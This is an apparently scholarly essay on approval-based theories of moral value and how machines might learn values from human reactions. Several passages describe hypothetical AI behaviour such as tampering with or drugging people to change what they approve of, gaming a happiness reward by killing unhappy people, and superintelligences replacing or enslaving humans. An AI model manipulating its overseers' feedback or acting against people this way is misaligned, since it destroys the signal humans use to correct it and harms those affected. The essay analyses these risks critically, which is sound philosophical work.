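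Smith distinguishes wanting praise from wanting to be praiseworthy, which means deserving praise even if nobody gives it. He writes that a man who applauds us for something we didn't do "applauds not us, but another person". If people had wanted only praise, they would have learned to imitate virtue and conceal their vices. To be really fit for society, they also had to want to be what they approve of in others. A machine that pursued approval as reward would resemble a person who wanted praise but didn't want to be praiseworthy.

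Smith gives the example of a man who bribes every judge in a court. Their unanimous decision wins him his lawsuit but can't assure him that he was in the right, and he wouldn't have bribed them if that were all he wanted to know. A machine that treats approval purely as evidence likewise has nothing to gain by tampering with people's reactions, because tampering would ruin the evidence. Most people, however, also want the praise itself, and Smith admits that even people far above the common level have sought it by unfair means.

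Smith thinks other people's agreement matters to us in proportion to our own uncertainty. A young poet can hardly tell whether a poem is beautiful and so depends on the public's opinion, while mathematicians, who can prove their results, are often indifferent to neglect. The household assistant could follow a similar rule by asking the family about the old drawings but not whether the dishwasher has finished.

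In Smith's account, a person whom the crowd wrongly condemns can appeal to an imagined spectator, "the man within the breast". But this spectator tries to see our conduct through other people's eyes, so their unanimous condemnation can shake his confidence. The authorities at Toulouse broke Jean Calas on the wheel for murdering his son, though he was innocent. With his last words, Calas asked the monk beside him whether the monk too could believe him guilty. Smith can offer people in this position only a further appeal to God.

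Scholars disagree about how much authority this gives the spectator. *Adam Smith's Impartial Spectator is Neither Divine nor an Ideal Observer* presents the spectator as a product of the limited human imagination, in reply to Klein, Swanson and Young (2025), who argue that God or a God-like being is the basis of its judgements. Smith's chapter gives some support to the more modest reading, since a higher court would be unnecessary if the spectator never erred.

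Motives are harder for a machine to establish than anything else Smith's spectator has to know. A machine can record what someone did and what he says about it. But Smith thinks a man may not know how far he acted from love of praise, so even his own account of his motives may be unreliable.

### Ideal observers and ideal conditions

In 1952 the philosopher Roderick Firth proposed a much more demanding observer. On his theory, judging an act right means believing that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way under ideal conditions. An ideal observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, is impartial, dispassionate and consistent, and is otherwise a normal person. Firth leaves open whether the reaction is a feeling, so a rationalist could accept the theory too. Because the theory refers to any ideal observer, it also requires that they all react the same way.

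Firth derives these traits from the reasons people already have for rejecting moral verdicts. We discount the opinion of someone who doesn't know what happened, who can't picture what it was like for the victim, or whose brother is the accused. Completely removing each of these defects gives one trait of the ideal observer.

No machine will ever receive a rating from an omniscient, unbiased observer, but it can observe people rejecting verdicts, including their own. For example, a woman withdraws a harsh judgement after hearing the other side, and a referee stands down because his daughter is playing. From many cases like these, a machine could learn how verdicts change as ignorance and bias decrease, and extrapolate from that trend. Nobody can check how reliable the extrapolation is, because nobody has come close to omniscience.

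David Lewis (1999), in *Dispositional theories of value*, starts from the formula that values are whatever we would tend to value under ideal conditions. He then has to explain what valuing is, what kinds of thing we can value, which conditions are ideal, who "we" are, and whether the formula holds necessarily. He argues that valuing something means wanting to want it, that conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing, and that "we" refers to the speaker and people like the speaker.

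If a man smokes every evening but wishes he had no taste for it, he desires cigarettes without valuing them. A machine that learned only from his shopping receipts would get his values wrong. It could learn more by asking him what he wishes he wanted, and still more by asking him after he had spent a week visiting a respiratory ward.

| Account | O: who approves | C: in what conditions | What a machine needs to know | What it can observe |
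|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual approval | Whoever reacts | Any | The reactions | All of it |
| Hume | Ordinary people capable of sympathy | Setting aside interest, mood and personal ties | Who is tied to whom, and how a character affects others | Most of this, but few fully corrected reactions |
| Smith | An impartial spectator | Well informed, and entering into the feelings of those concerned | Acts, motives, gratitude and resentment | Acts and what people say; motives only indirectly |
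| Firth | Any ideal observer | Omniscience, vivid imagination, impartiality, calm, consistency | How such a being would react | Which verdicts people reject, and why |
| Lewis | The speaker and people like him | Full imaginative acquaintance | What they would want to want | What they say they wish they wanted |

Every account except actual approval depends on what people would feel in circumstances they are mostly not in. A machine can get some evidence of this by changing the circumstances a little. Before asking the mother whether to throw out a drawing, it can tell her that the child still looks at it. It can ask again the next morning, or invite her to imagine that the drawing was her own. If it can predict how her answer will change, it has information about her idealised approval that it couldn't get from any number of first reactions.

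### A pill that makes people approve of cruelty

Suppose someone invents a pill that makes people approve of cruelty, and everybody takes it. Would cruelty then be good?

If actual approval is the standard, a pill that made people approve of murder would make murder right. *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, an article on the AI alignment website Arbital, shows how strange this is by imagining someone deciding whether to take a pill that will make him think it right to murder twelve-year-olds in secret. He should not reason that the pill is fine because the murders will be right by the time he commits them. A machine that reasoned this way about its users would count changing what they approve of as improving the world, and that might be easier than doing anything they approve of now. The philosopher C. D. Broad argued similarly in the 1940s that if people came to approve of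 slavery, we should say that they had become worse, not that slavery had become right.

If the approval that counts is idealised, the answer depends on how the pill works. If it convinces people that the victims don't mind, full information cancels its effect. If it makes them favour whoever is being cruel, impartiality cancels it. A pill that changes the feelings themselves is harder to deal with, because people then know exactly what the victim suffers and enjoy it. Hume could say that these people no longer count because they have lost the sympathy that an observer needs. Firth has more trouble, because his ideal observer is "otherwise normal", and once everyone has taken the pill it is normal to delight in suffering. Either of them could insist on human beings as they were before the pill, but would then have to explain why those are the ones who matter.

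Some philosophers therefore fix the standard to the dispositions people actually have now. David Wiggins suggested a move of this kind, called rigidifying. When we ask whether cruelty would be good if everyone approved of it, "good" means what people with our present sentiments would approve of after idealisation, and those sentiments include a strong wish not to be at the mercy of others. The question isn't about the different sentiments of the people we are imagining.

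The theory that Arbital sets out, a version of which comes from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, works the same way. It compares rightness to the number of apples on a table. A pill that changes how many apples you think there are doesn't change how many there are. If it changed your brain so much that you were no longer counting apples, you would be answering a different question. Likewise, "right" refers to the result of a particular calculation, namely what the speaker's present mind would conclude with more knowledge, more arguments to consider, and better self-understanding and self-control. After taking the pill, the murderer wants something other than what is right.

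The starting point is fixed, but the conclusions can differ greatly from what the person now believes. In an example from Arbital, ancient Greeks have to program a superintelligent machine and tell it to promote glorious deaths in battle. They would have done better to ask for whatever they would want after learning more and thinking longer. A machine built on this theory also gains nothing by drugging its users, because the drug would not change the machine's standard.

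Peter Railton objects to fixing the standard because he thinks what is good for a person changes as the person does, much as what tastes sweet depends on who is tasting it. If the household assistant fixed its idea of the child's good when she was six, it might still be protecting her drawings when she was thirty. Railton can say this without conceding that cruelty would become right, because he thinks its wrongness depends on its consequences, and the pain would still be bad for victims who were averse to it.

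A more troubling problem is that the altered people could also fix "good" to their own dispositions and insist, as confidently as we do, that kindness would remain bad even if a pill made everyone approve of it. The theory identifies which dispositions are ours but gives us no reason to think they are better. Lewis denies that his account implies that different things would have been values if we had been differently disposed, but admits that "it comes too close for comfort". Clarke avoids the problem because he thinks cruelty is unfit whatever anybody feels, but he has to defend the claim that fitness exists.

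### What deserves approval

The altered people approve of cruelty, but cruelty doesn't deserve their approval. Fitting-attitude theories build this idea into their definition of goodness, on which a thing is good if and only if, and because, it is fitting to approve of it. John McDowell, who holds a related view, compares value with colour. Whether something is red may depend on its being disposed to look red to us, but a valuable thing has to *merit* our response, whether or not we respond. On this view, the pill changes how people respond to cruelty without changing the response it merits.

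This is a middle position between approval theories and rational-relations accounts. Unlike Clarke's account, it explains value through approval, but it brings back the reasons that Hume argued could not be the source of moral distinctions. One difficulty is determining which reasons count.

Suppose an evil demon threatens to hurt you unless you admire him for making the threat. You have an excellent reason to admire him. If something were admirable simply because there was sufficient reason to admire it, the demon would be admirable, and he clearly isn't. Philosophers call the threat the wrong kind of reason.

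Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson try to identify the right kind of reason by examining what an attitude represents. Envy presents a rival as having something desirable that you lack. If a colleague gets the promotion you wanted, your envy may be fitting even if it is petty and bad for you, because neither fact bears on whether she has something desirable. Similarly, the demon's threat makes it prudent to admire him but gives him none of the qualities that admiration would represent him as having.

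Ratings often reflect reasons of the wrong kind. A child who hopes to stay up for another bedtime story might tell the assistant that the first was wonderful, and a guest might praise the soup to spare the cook's feelings. To discount these reactions, a machine would have to know why people gave them and whether those reasons concerned the thing they praised, and a thumbs-up doesn't contain that information.

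The proposal is easier to apply to envy than to approval, because we can describe what envy represents without mentioning moral value. If approval represents its object as good, however, then it is fitting only when the object is good, and we still need an account of what makes it good. McDowell accepts something like this circularity. He regards values and our responses to them as siblings, neither of which explains the other. Christine Tappolet gives value priority, so that admiring Pierre is correct if he is admirable, much as a belief is correct if it is true. On her view, we can learn about value from our emotions, but they don't constitute it. In the terms used earlier, this makes approval evidence of value rather than the standard for it.

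In a passage that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Adam Smith complains that systems that base virtue on the suitableness of a feeling to its object, including Clarke's, provide no measure of suitableness. Smith thinks the only measure is the sympathetic feelings of an impartial and well-informed spectator. On this view, a machine could investigate suitableness by studying people, but suitableness would again depend on human feelings, which a pill could change.

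Reasons can also enter through C, as in Michael Smith's analysis of rightness by what we would want if we were fully rational. Smith (1989) gives the uncontroversial example that reason requires us to desire the means to our ends. He suggests that it might also require limited altruism, the principle that if somebody is in pain and you can relieve it, doing so is to that extent desirable. If so, someone who recognised that he could relieve another person's pain but saw nothing desirable in doing so would be making a mistake in reasoning. Most people who had taken the pill would be making this mistake.

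With this principle in C, an approval theory comes close to Clarke's, since it contains a relation between circumstances and acts that reason is supposed to grasp. Smith doesn't prove that the principle is valid. He accepts that if no principles of this sort are valid, all judgements that an act is right are strictly false, unless we revise our idea of rightness. Lewis thought the approach achieved nothing, and said that counting the disposition to value genuine values as part of rationality is only juggling with terms. Smith quotes this remark in order to reject it.

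### Can anyone choose the conditions without using values?

Lewis's complaint raises the suspicion that, in every version of the schema, a theorist can choose the conditions C only by already knowing which things are good and then looking for conditions in which people would approve of them.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents the problem as a dilemma named after Plato's dialogue *Euthyphro*. If the theorist describes the observer in terms of value, for instance as virtuous, the theory presupposes some values that don't depend on approval. If the theorist avoids such terms, the observer's approval may be arbitrary. Russ Shafer-Landau worries that an observer described without value terms might approve of ethnic cleansing, though he admits he has no conclusive argument that this must happen.

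Firth's list answers the first half of the dilemma fairly well. Consistency and knowledge of non-moral facts are not moral notions, and we can define an impartial observer as one whose reactions stay the same when the people involved change places. So the definition needn't be circular. But the theorist still has to explain why she defines goodness by the reactions of observers with these traits rather than by those of drunk or vindictive observers.

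Even if nobody could find a counterexample to the list, we could still question its authority. Mark Johnston points out that saying people would value something in certain conditions describes it but doesn't yet commend it. Richard Joyce compares the belief that an ideal observer would disapprove of an act with the belief that drunken Vikings would mock it. Someone could accept either belief and rationally be unmoved. Arbital answers a related objection from G. E. Moore, that we can always ask whether what we would want after reflection is really good. It replies that two things can be identical without this being obvious, so the question may feel open until we have thought about it for a long time. That would explain why the question feels open, but it wouldn't give the unmoved person a reason to care.

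David Enoch raises a different difficulty for sentimentalists, who must explain why they idealise at all. When we measure how warm a room is, we keep the thermometer away from the radiator because the room's temperature doesn't depend on our reading. Someone who thinks that values are independent of us can explain the importance of knowledge and impartiality in the same way, as conditions in which we are more likely to get the values right. A designer who uses approval as evidence can also say this, provided she has some view of what else determines value. A theorist who makes approval the standard cannot, and Enoch thinks that any other reason she gives will be ad hoc or will implicitly rely on independent values.

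Hume's practical reason for adopting a common point of view is the most promising reply. Antti Kauppinen develops it into a general test: the ideal perspective is the one that most reliably avoids the practical problems caused by our uncorrected attitudes. Without assuming anything about independent values, this test explains why we discount moods and family loyalties. It is less helpful with the pill, which would end all disagreement about cruelty. Kauppinen could answer that the victims would still suffer and resist, which is clearly a practical problem. But if the pill also made the victims submit, anyone who thinks they would still be wronged is relying on more than the avoidance of practical problems.

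Firth could say that he found the conditions in the way people already settle moral questions, rather than choosing them himself. Enoch responds that the best explanation of this practice is that people assume there are independent moral facts. He may be right about what people assume, but people can be wrong about what their own practices require.

If Firth's method is sound, a machine could learn C as well as O from what people do. Someone who says "You're only saying that because you're angry" is disapproving of somebody's disapproval, and a machine can record that like any other reaction. Yudkowsky's theory relies on similar judgements. It has to separate valid arguments from anything else that would change a person's mind, such as a rotating pattern of pixels that hacks the brain. It does this using the conditions we would endorse for making that distinction.

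This procedure is circular because it uses people's values to decide which of their reactions count, but it can still teach a machine something. People's second thoughts often overturn their first reactions and contain information those reactions lack. But what the machine learns depends on whose second thoughts it uses. In a town where everyone had taken the pill, people might tell a dissenter, "You only object because you feel sorry for him", and a machine that learned C there would discount pity as a bias.

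## Why build a machine's values on approval rather than on moral reasoning?

A designer who sees no way to specify whose approval counts could instead give the machine moral principles to reason from. Most designers have relied on people's reactions anyway, and some of their reasons are much stronger than others.

One reason is that values are hard to write down. Nick Bostrom observes in *Superintelligence* that the definition of a moral term has to end in things a computer can manipulate, such as machine operations and the contents of memory. A programmer who typed "keep whatever matters to the child" would have to define "matters", and then every word in that definition. A machine that learns from the child's reactions doesn't need the definition. The computer scientist Ernest Davis, in a reply quoted in the reading-group guide *Superintelligence 20*, thinks Bostrom exaggerates the problem.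 He points out that machines as good at manipulating people as Bostrom expects would need a good understanding of what people consider moral. If Davis is right, a machine can learn morality without anyone programming it in. But it might learn as much from novels and works of philosophy as from smiles and frowns, so the argument supports learning from approval only indirectly, as one way of learning values.

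The guide also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's objection that the belief in extremely complex values is closely related to anti-realism, the view that no moral facts exist independently of us, which is relatively unpopular among philosophers. If Clarke or Price was right, the basic moral principles might fit on a page. One of the guide's readers replies that human beings are complicated, so what is valuable may be complicated too, even if moral facts are independent of us. Both could be true, since "Keep your promises" is a short rule but recognising a promise takes a lot of knowledge.

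A second argument starts from disagreement among philosophers. Dargasz (2025), in *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, notes that no ethical theory is widely accepted, so designers have no agreed theory to build in. People with different theories still often react alike, and hardly any of them would approve of a robot that burned a child's drawings for fun. However, Kornai, Bukatin and Zombori (2023), in *Safety without alignment*, draw the opposite conclusion from disagreement. They think people's values differ so much, both within and between societies, that "human values" is not a well-defined target, and that harmonising them would take decades if not centuries. Disagreement supports using approval only if people disagree less about particular situations than about theories.

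Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, that a high level of intelligence can serve almost any final goal, suggests that a designer can't rely on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself what is good. Oxford University Press's *What might superintelligences value?* traces this position to Hume, and contrasts it with the view of Kant's followers that the desires of rational beings will ultimately converge. The Humean view seems reasonable for minds that might begin as programs for making paperclips, fighting wars or winning at chess. But the essay warns that convergence could be worse for us. Superintelligent machines might discover some cosmic purpose in which human beings don't matter, and even machines designed to be friendly might then reluctantly set us aside. Either way, a designer has a reason to tie a machine's aims to people from the start, which could be done through approval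 or by programming in a principle about how to treat people.

The argument from unspoken knowledge supports approval more directly. Suppose a household assistant, while dusting, moves a pair of reading glasses that belonged to an old man's late wife, and he flinches. He would never have thought to list the glasses as something to leave alone, and he may be unable to explain why moving them six inches matters. If Haidt is right that moral judgements begin as sudden feelings, the flinch may be better evidence of what he values than any explanation he could give.

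People's reactions also reveal things they would rather not put into words. Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2018), in *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence*, recall that Amazon spent four years on a system for reviewing job applications and halted the project in 2018, after finding that the system had learned a bias towards men from data mostly about men, without any instruction to prefer them.

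Finally, reactions are plentiful and easy to record. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, make a similar point about preferences. Social scientists know how to measure preferences and machine-learning researchers know how to extract them from data, while many moral notions are hard to measure. They add that a target isn't the right one just because it is easier to hit. The abundance of ratings does more to explain why companies use them than to show that they should.

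### Proposals that start from people's reactions

The computer scientist Bill Hibbard outlines one proposal on a slide headed *What is This Thing Called Love?* Fairly simple machines first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Designers then hard-wire this ability into intelligent machines as innate emotional values, so that human happiness reinforces a machine's behaviour and unhappiness discourages it. The intelligent machines also learn to predict the future, as investors' programs try to predict share prices, so they can choose actions by their likely effect on people's happiness and quality of life.

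Hibbard warns against using average happiness as the reward. If three people's happiness scores are 8, 7 and 3, the average is 6, and killing the least happy person raises it to 7.5. Using the total instead would remove the incentive in this case, since the killing lowers it from 18 to 15, but not if a miserable person's score can be negative. Hibbard wants the machine to care about each person separately, as a mother values every child, and to leave people alone when they want it to. But a mother with two children and one circus ticket still has to choose between them, and the comparison doesn't tell a machine how to make such choices.

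The proposal treats approval as reward but uses happiness as the signal, and the two can differ. For example, a boy may scream when a nurse vaccinates him while his parents approve. A machine that predicted both his mood and his quality of life could handle this case, but it would still have a reason to alter people's faces and voices directly. Eliezer Yudkowsky's objection that it might fill the world with tiny smiling faces concerns how it would generalise from the smiles it had seen.

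Davis proposes that the designer name a collection of admirable people who are now dead, and whose biographies the machine has read, and give the machine one instruction: "Don't do anything that these people would have mostly seriously disapproved of." The people have to be dead because a machine could satisfy the same rule about living people by manipulating what they disapproved of. One reader of the guide objects that a machine could rewrite the biographies instead. Another replies that the machine's goal should refer to the people themselves and not to books about them, since rewriting a biography of Florence Nightingale doesn't change what she would have thought.

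Davis offers the rule only as a minimum to stop a superintelligent machine from exterminating or enslaving us, not as a guide to everyday decisions. It would be of little use in the household, since few great figures of the past would have seriously disapproved of throwing out a crayon drawing. The rule also only forbids actions, so a machine that did nothing would mostly comply with it. Davis grants that a machine would need a very powerful understanding of people to follow the rule, but says the same is true of all Bostrom's solutions. He also doubts that it would be hard to make a machine follow a morality that it understands, but he gives little attention to the difference between predicting people's reactions and being motivated by them.

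Davis opposes asking the machine to find a better morality than ours. The King of Brobdingnag in *Gulliver's Travels* judges human beings to be odious vermin, and a superintelligent machine might agree with him and decide to replace us. Davis thinks we would have a right to resist that decision, however wise it was. He would feel safer with a machine guided by the morality of 2014, or even of 1700. But many respected people in 1700 saw nothing wrong with the slave trade, so that date is a strange choice for someone who wants to rule out enslavement. Whether the machine would protect everyone depends on whom the designer lists as admirable, and that choice reflects her own values. Another of the guide's readers complains that future technology will raise moral questions nobody has yet considered. Kornai and colleagues ask, for example, what the sanctity of life would mean for beings that could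 be copied or restarted without loss.

Sotala (2016), in *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, thinks that designers first need a better account of what a human value is. Economists usually define a person's preferences by what she chooses, and ignore the mental processes behind the choice. In one experiment, children could point to a tray with five treats or a tray with two, and received the treats on the tray they had not pointed at. Three-year-olds often pointed at the five even though they understood the rule. From their choices alone, we would have to conclude that they wanted fewer treats.

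Choices also don't show how a value should extend to new circumstances. American law once held that a landowner owned everything above his land to an indefinite height. When aeroplanes arrived, Congress made the air a public highway, and the Supreme Court upheld this in 1946. A machine that had learned only that people favoured unlimited ownership couldn't have predicted that they would hardly mind losing the air above their rooftops.

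Sotala bases his own definition on reinforcement learning. No animal can observe how its actions affect its lifetime reproductive success, so evolution gave animals rewards for things that tended to help, such as eating. An animal that learns from rewards benefits from grouping situations that lead to similar rewards, even if they look different. DeepMind's Atari-playing program did this in *Space Invaders*, where it formed similar representations of screens with similar expected scores. Sotala suggests that human values are concepts of this kind, covering situations in which we have received rewards before, and that we come to value them for their own sake. He thinks the brain records how much reward to expect from a concept at least partly as affect, the pleasant or unpleasant feeling that comes with thinking about it.

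If this is right, the mother's anger about the drawing is attached to a concept such as "things my child made", and a machine that identified the concept could infer that it should take care of the clay dog too. Affect also changes with circumstances, as a record of value should. Rats normally dislike very salty water, but rats that lack salt both want it and like it. Sotala acknowledges that people can want things they don't like, and he only conjectures that liking is the better guide to what they truly value.

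One of Sotala's examples is a problem for the definition. A woman who is afraid of snakes turns down invitations to the zoo, and may in time become anxious about any situation where someone might invite her. Sotala takes this as evidence that feelings spread from one situation to those that lead to it, much as value does in a reinforcement learner. But she may think a day at the zoo is good and wish she could enjoy one. A machine that inferred her values from her feelings would protect her from invitations. It therefore needs some way to correct for such feelings, which brings back the idealised conditions that Hume and Lewis tried to describe.

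Another proposal would socialise machines much as people socialise children. Designers would make a robot sensitive to frowns, tones of voice and other unspoken signs, and give it something like the human need for acceptance. It would treat any difference between its behaviour and what people showed they wanted as an error to reduce. Supporters regard morality as the art of living together, and think people manage it mostly by picking up cues and seldom by applying principles. They admit that conformity can preserve bad customs as well as good ones. In an office where everyone makes fun of the new cleaner, a robot designed only to avoid disapproval would learn to join in, and if one person objected and the others rolled their eyes, it would learn not to object. To do better, it would need some way to judge whether a custom was justified.

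### Imitated values and anchored values

Kim and colleagues call alignment "mimetic" if it imitates what people do, say or prefer, and "anchored" if it ties a machine's behaviour to things worth having for their own sake, such as honesty, fairness and health. A machine with mimetic values would be as honest as the average person, while one with anchored values would lie only in cases that moral philosophers generally excuse, such as when a madman with a gun asks where your wife is.

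Kim and colleagues argue that mimetic alignment derives "ought" from "is". A designer can avoid this by adding a premise such as "machines ought to have our values", but Kim and colleagues reject that premise because most people cheat a little, and a machine that copied them would do harm. They also think the premise defeats itself, because people don't want to have the values they observe in others.

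Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned to converse from Twitter users, some of whom sent it racist and misogynistic messages, and it soon replied with similar ones. A robotic wheelchair that learned from pedestrians behaved much better, keeping to the right as they did. Kim and colleagues suggest that the same method could have produced a "demon wheelchair" on a crowded street in New York. The wheelchair behaved well because its designers had it learn from considerate people, so the designers had already decided what counted as good conduct.

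These examples are stronger evidence against copying people's conduct than against learning from their disapproval. New Yorkers who jostle others still object to being jostled, so a wheelchair that learned from their complaints might become quite polite. And if people don't want the values they see in others, that is also a fact about what they approve of. But people can also approve of things that are wrong. Kim and colleagues point to Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837, where the delegates voted 77 to 45 to deny black men the vote.

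A designer who uses approval only as evidence can admit that the delegates were wrong, but she needs some reason to trust the evidence in general. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* raises this problem for a program that learned from the judgements of professional ethicists. It argues that we can't tell whether the experts' intuitions are reliable until we know the correct principles, and that once we know those we don't need the experts. But we could test the experts without knowing the principles, by using cases that are beyond serious doubt. We could then rely on them, cautiously, in harder cases, as a court might trust a witness whose checkable claims have proved true.

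To avoid relying on intuitions at all, Kim and colleagues propose a rule of generalisation. If I take certain reasons to justify my action, consistency requires me to accept that they justify the same action for anyone else who has them. Suppose I want a watch that is on display in a shop, and I could get away with stealing it. They write my plan as follows:

> (C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a)) ⇒ₐ A(a)

Here *a* is the agent, C₁ means that she would like an item on display, C₂ means that she can get away with stealing it, and A means that she steals it. The arrow means that she takes the two conditions to justify the theft. The plan is ethical only if this is true:

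> ◇ₐ P( C₁(a) ∧ C₂(a) ∧ A(a) ∧ ∀x (C₁(x) ∧ C₂(x) ⇒ₓ A(x)) )

For her plan to be ethical, she must be able to believe rationally (◇ₐ) that it is physically possible (P) for her to want the item, steal it and get away with it while everyone else in her position also takes these reasons to justify stealing. She can't believe this, because shops would then lock up their goods and she would no longer get away with it, so the plan is unethical.

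Observation has a limited role in this design. A machine needs information about what shops would do, for example, but doesn't rely on people's opinions about whether theft is wrong. Kim and colleagues suggest that a poll could give a first approximation to what it is rational to believe about the shops' behavior. They expect the best systems to be hybrids that use principles to determine what must be true for an action to be ethical, and observation to determine whether it is true.

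The test depends heavily on how the agent describes her reasons. A thief who steals only from shops whose guard is off sick on a Tuesday could want everyone to do the same, because there would be too few such thefts for shops to respond. Kim and colleagues require the reasons to be as general as the agent really takes them to be. This rules out inventing details afterwards, but an agent who sincerely has narrow reasons could still pass. The test's explanation of why shoplifting is wrong is also odd, since most people think it is wrong because of what it does to the shopkeeper. Kim and colleagues have two further principles, respect for autonomy and maximising utility, that might account for that harm. Finally, someone could agree that her plan fails the test and still ask why she ought to care.

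### Could any rational agent deny others their freedom?

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth thought he could answer that question with premises no agent can reject. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019) set out the main steps of his argument in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories*, roughly as follows.

1. I act voluntarily for some purpose that I have chosen.
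2. I regard this purpose as good.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatever.
4. So my freedom and well-being are necessary goods, at least for me.
5. So I have a right to them, which other agents ought to respect.
6. So every agent who acts for purposes has the same right.

The last step is like Clarke's argument about equity. If I have the right simply because I act for purposes, consistency requires me to grant it to everyone else who acts for purposes. Gewirth calls this conclusion the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires each agent to respect the freedom and well-being of others as well as its own.

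Kornai (2014), in *Bounding the impact of AGI*, proposes using Gewirth's principle to restrain artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning machines that can act for purposes and reason about consequences at least as well as people can. He estimates that safety would require no more than one error in 10⁶⁴ logical operations. No physical lock could be that reliable, since physicists know even the best-measured constants to only about twelve digits. Mathematics can offer firmer guarantees. For example, no machine can square the circle with ruler and compass, whatever its intelligence or goals. Kornai hopes to establish Gewirth's principle with the same certainty.

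Kornai and his later co-authors add that a machine's alignment with human values may fade as it develops. Its rationality, they argue, can only increase, because more rational machines would outcompete the others, so a restraint that depends on reasoning would grow stronger over time. In *Ultrafinitism and epistemic limitations*, Kornai (2025) still holds that an agent submits to the principle by declaring that it can set its own goals.

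Fuenmayor and Benzmüller encoded Gewirth's argument in a formal logic and checked it with a proof assistant, a program that verifies each step of a proof. They found and repaired some minor faults. *Designing Normative Theories for Ethical and Legal Reasoning* (2019) reports that the steps of the computer proof correspond directly to steps in Gewirth's argument. Such a check can show that the conclusion follows from the premises and definitions as encoded, but it can't show that those premises and definitions are true. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller say they don't aim to defend the theory.

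The weakest step is from 4 to 5, where something I need becomes something I have a right to. A chess player may need her queen to win, and will try to keep it, but she doesn't think her opponent acts wrongly in taking it. Gewirth can reply that she could give up chess, whereas nobody can give up freedom and well-being and still pursue any purpose. This shows that the need is extremely serious, but an agent could still defend itself without claiming any right. If step 5 means only that, from my point of view, others ought to leave me alone, then generalising it shows only that every agent can say the same from its own point of view. I can accept this without having any reason to leave them alone.

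Kornai admits other difficulties, which would remain even if the proof succeeded. A machine might not recognise human beings as agents whom the principle protects, just as people have often failed to recognise one another. The logic itself might contain an error. And although a machine could reject the principle only by contradicting itself, Kornai concedes that many people live comfortably with contradictions. This last difficulty undermines the comparison with geometry, because denying the theorem doesn't make it possible to square the circle, whereas a machine that contradicts itself can still imprison someone.

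For the principle to govern what a machine does, its designers have to put the part that reasons in charge of the part that pursues rewards. Kornai and colleagues call this Hume's problem, after his claim that reason is the slave of the passions. They note that in human beings either part can prevail. Nobody can commit suicide by holding her breath, because the lower brain takes over, but people do volunteer for dangerous missions against their instincts. They have no solution yet and propose to test different combinations in a closed environment where the only outside tool a machine can use is a theorem prover.

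### Teaching a machine reasons

Recent work in reinforcement learning tries to combine human feedback with reasons. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) argue that when agents learn morality from feedback alone, their good behaviour doesn't carry over to new environments, and they can't justify a decision except by saying that it maximised their reward. If a friend serves us a vegan lunch and says she thought it was the right thing to do, we may be satisfied, but we expect a machine to justify its decisions more fully.

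In one example, someone is deciding whether to buy a plane ticket or give the money to Doctors Without Borders. She gets things right if she donates because people are dying, but not if she donates because most doctors have brown eyes, even though the charity receives the same amount. A person who saw only the donation would rate it equally highly in both cases, and a machine that learned from the ratings might learn either reason.

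Knoks and Slavkovik also separate right and wrong from good and bad. An action can be more or less good, or neutral, but it is either right or wrong. Reward is like goodness because it is a number that can be higher, lower or zero, so it expresses prohibitions awkwardly. If a delivery robot loses five points for pushing someone off a bridge and gains six for arriving on time, it will push someone off when that is the only way to arrive on time.

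Dargasz, in a master's thesis at Saarland University, designs an agent for this setting. The agent has to carry a package across a narrow bridge where people are walking, and sometimes one of them falls into the river and will drown unless the agent helps. It reasons with default rules, which hold unless something more important overrides them. If someone is in the water, one rule obliges the agent to rescue her, and if someone is on the bridge, another obliges it not to push her off. A ranking of the rules determines which one the agent follows when it can't obey both. Separate parts of the program then make sure that it acts accordingly, for instance by blocking forbidden moves.

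The agent learns its rules from a moral judge, who might be a group of people with a stake in what it does. If the agent passes a drowning woman and carries on with its delivery, the judge tells it that her being in the water was a reason to rescue her, and the agent adds that rule. Giving the reason is much more informative than scolding. A household assistant that was told "a child made that" after throwing out a drawing could much more easily tell that it should keep a clay dog the child had made.

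In simulated bridge worlds, Dargasz's prototype learned such rules and followed them. But the judge was another program, which was presumably more consistent than a group of stakeholders would be. Dargasz sees it as an advantage that the design doesn't presuppose access to the moral truth, but this makes the judge's opinions matter a great deal. In one of her examples, the agent learns to rank rescuing above not pushing, and decides to push one person off the bridge to save another from drowning. She calls this arguably sound reasoning, though many people would be appalled by it. A judge who shared their reaction would teach the opposite ranking, and the agent would reason just as well from that. Reasons help the agent apply what it has learned and explain itself, but its starting points still come from what somebody approves of.

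### What evolution does to both sides

Dale and Saad discuss an argument that threatens these starting points, wherever a designer gets them. Suppose you believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then find out that somebody gave you a pill to make you believe it. The belief may still be true (one species does grow wild there), but you no longer have a good reason to hold it. According to evolutionary debunking arguments, our values are unjustified in the same way, because natural selection shaped them and doesn't track moral truth. Sharon Street, for example, argues that knowing moral truths would not have helped our ancestors reproduce, so it is extremely unlikely that evolution led us to them.

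If approval is meant as evidence of a value that doesn't depend on us, Street's debunking argument badly weakens it, because selection would have made parents angry on their children's behalf whether or not the anger was merited. The same objection applies to moral intuition. Price thought that the understanding perceives what is right, but Street can ask why selection would have given us an understanding that does so. Debunking therefore gives no reason to prefer ethicists' intuitions to ordinary people's reactions, or a moral judge to a thumbs-up button. An argument like Gewirth's is less exposed because it is meant to start from what any agent must accept, not from what evolution made us care about. That makes its gap between needing something and having a right to it a more serious problem.

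More limited versions of the argument undermine only some values. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer argue that evolution undermines egoism but not impartial concern for everyone. François Jaquet argues that it undermines favouritism towards our own species. A machine built on these conclusions could still learn from people's approval, but would give less weight to reactions that favoured the person reacting or her own group.

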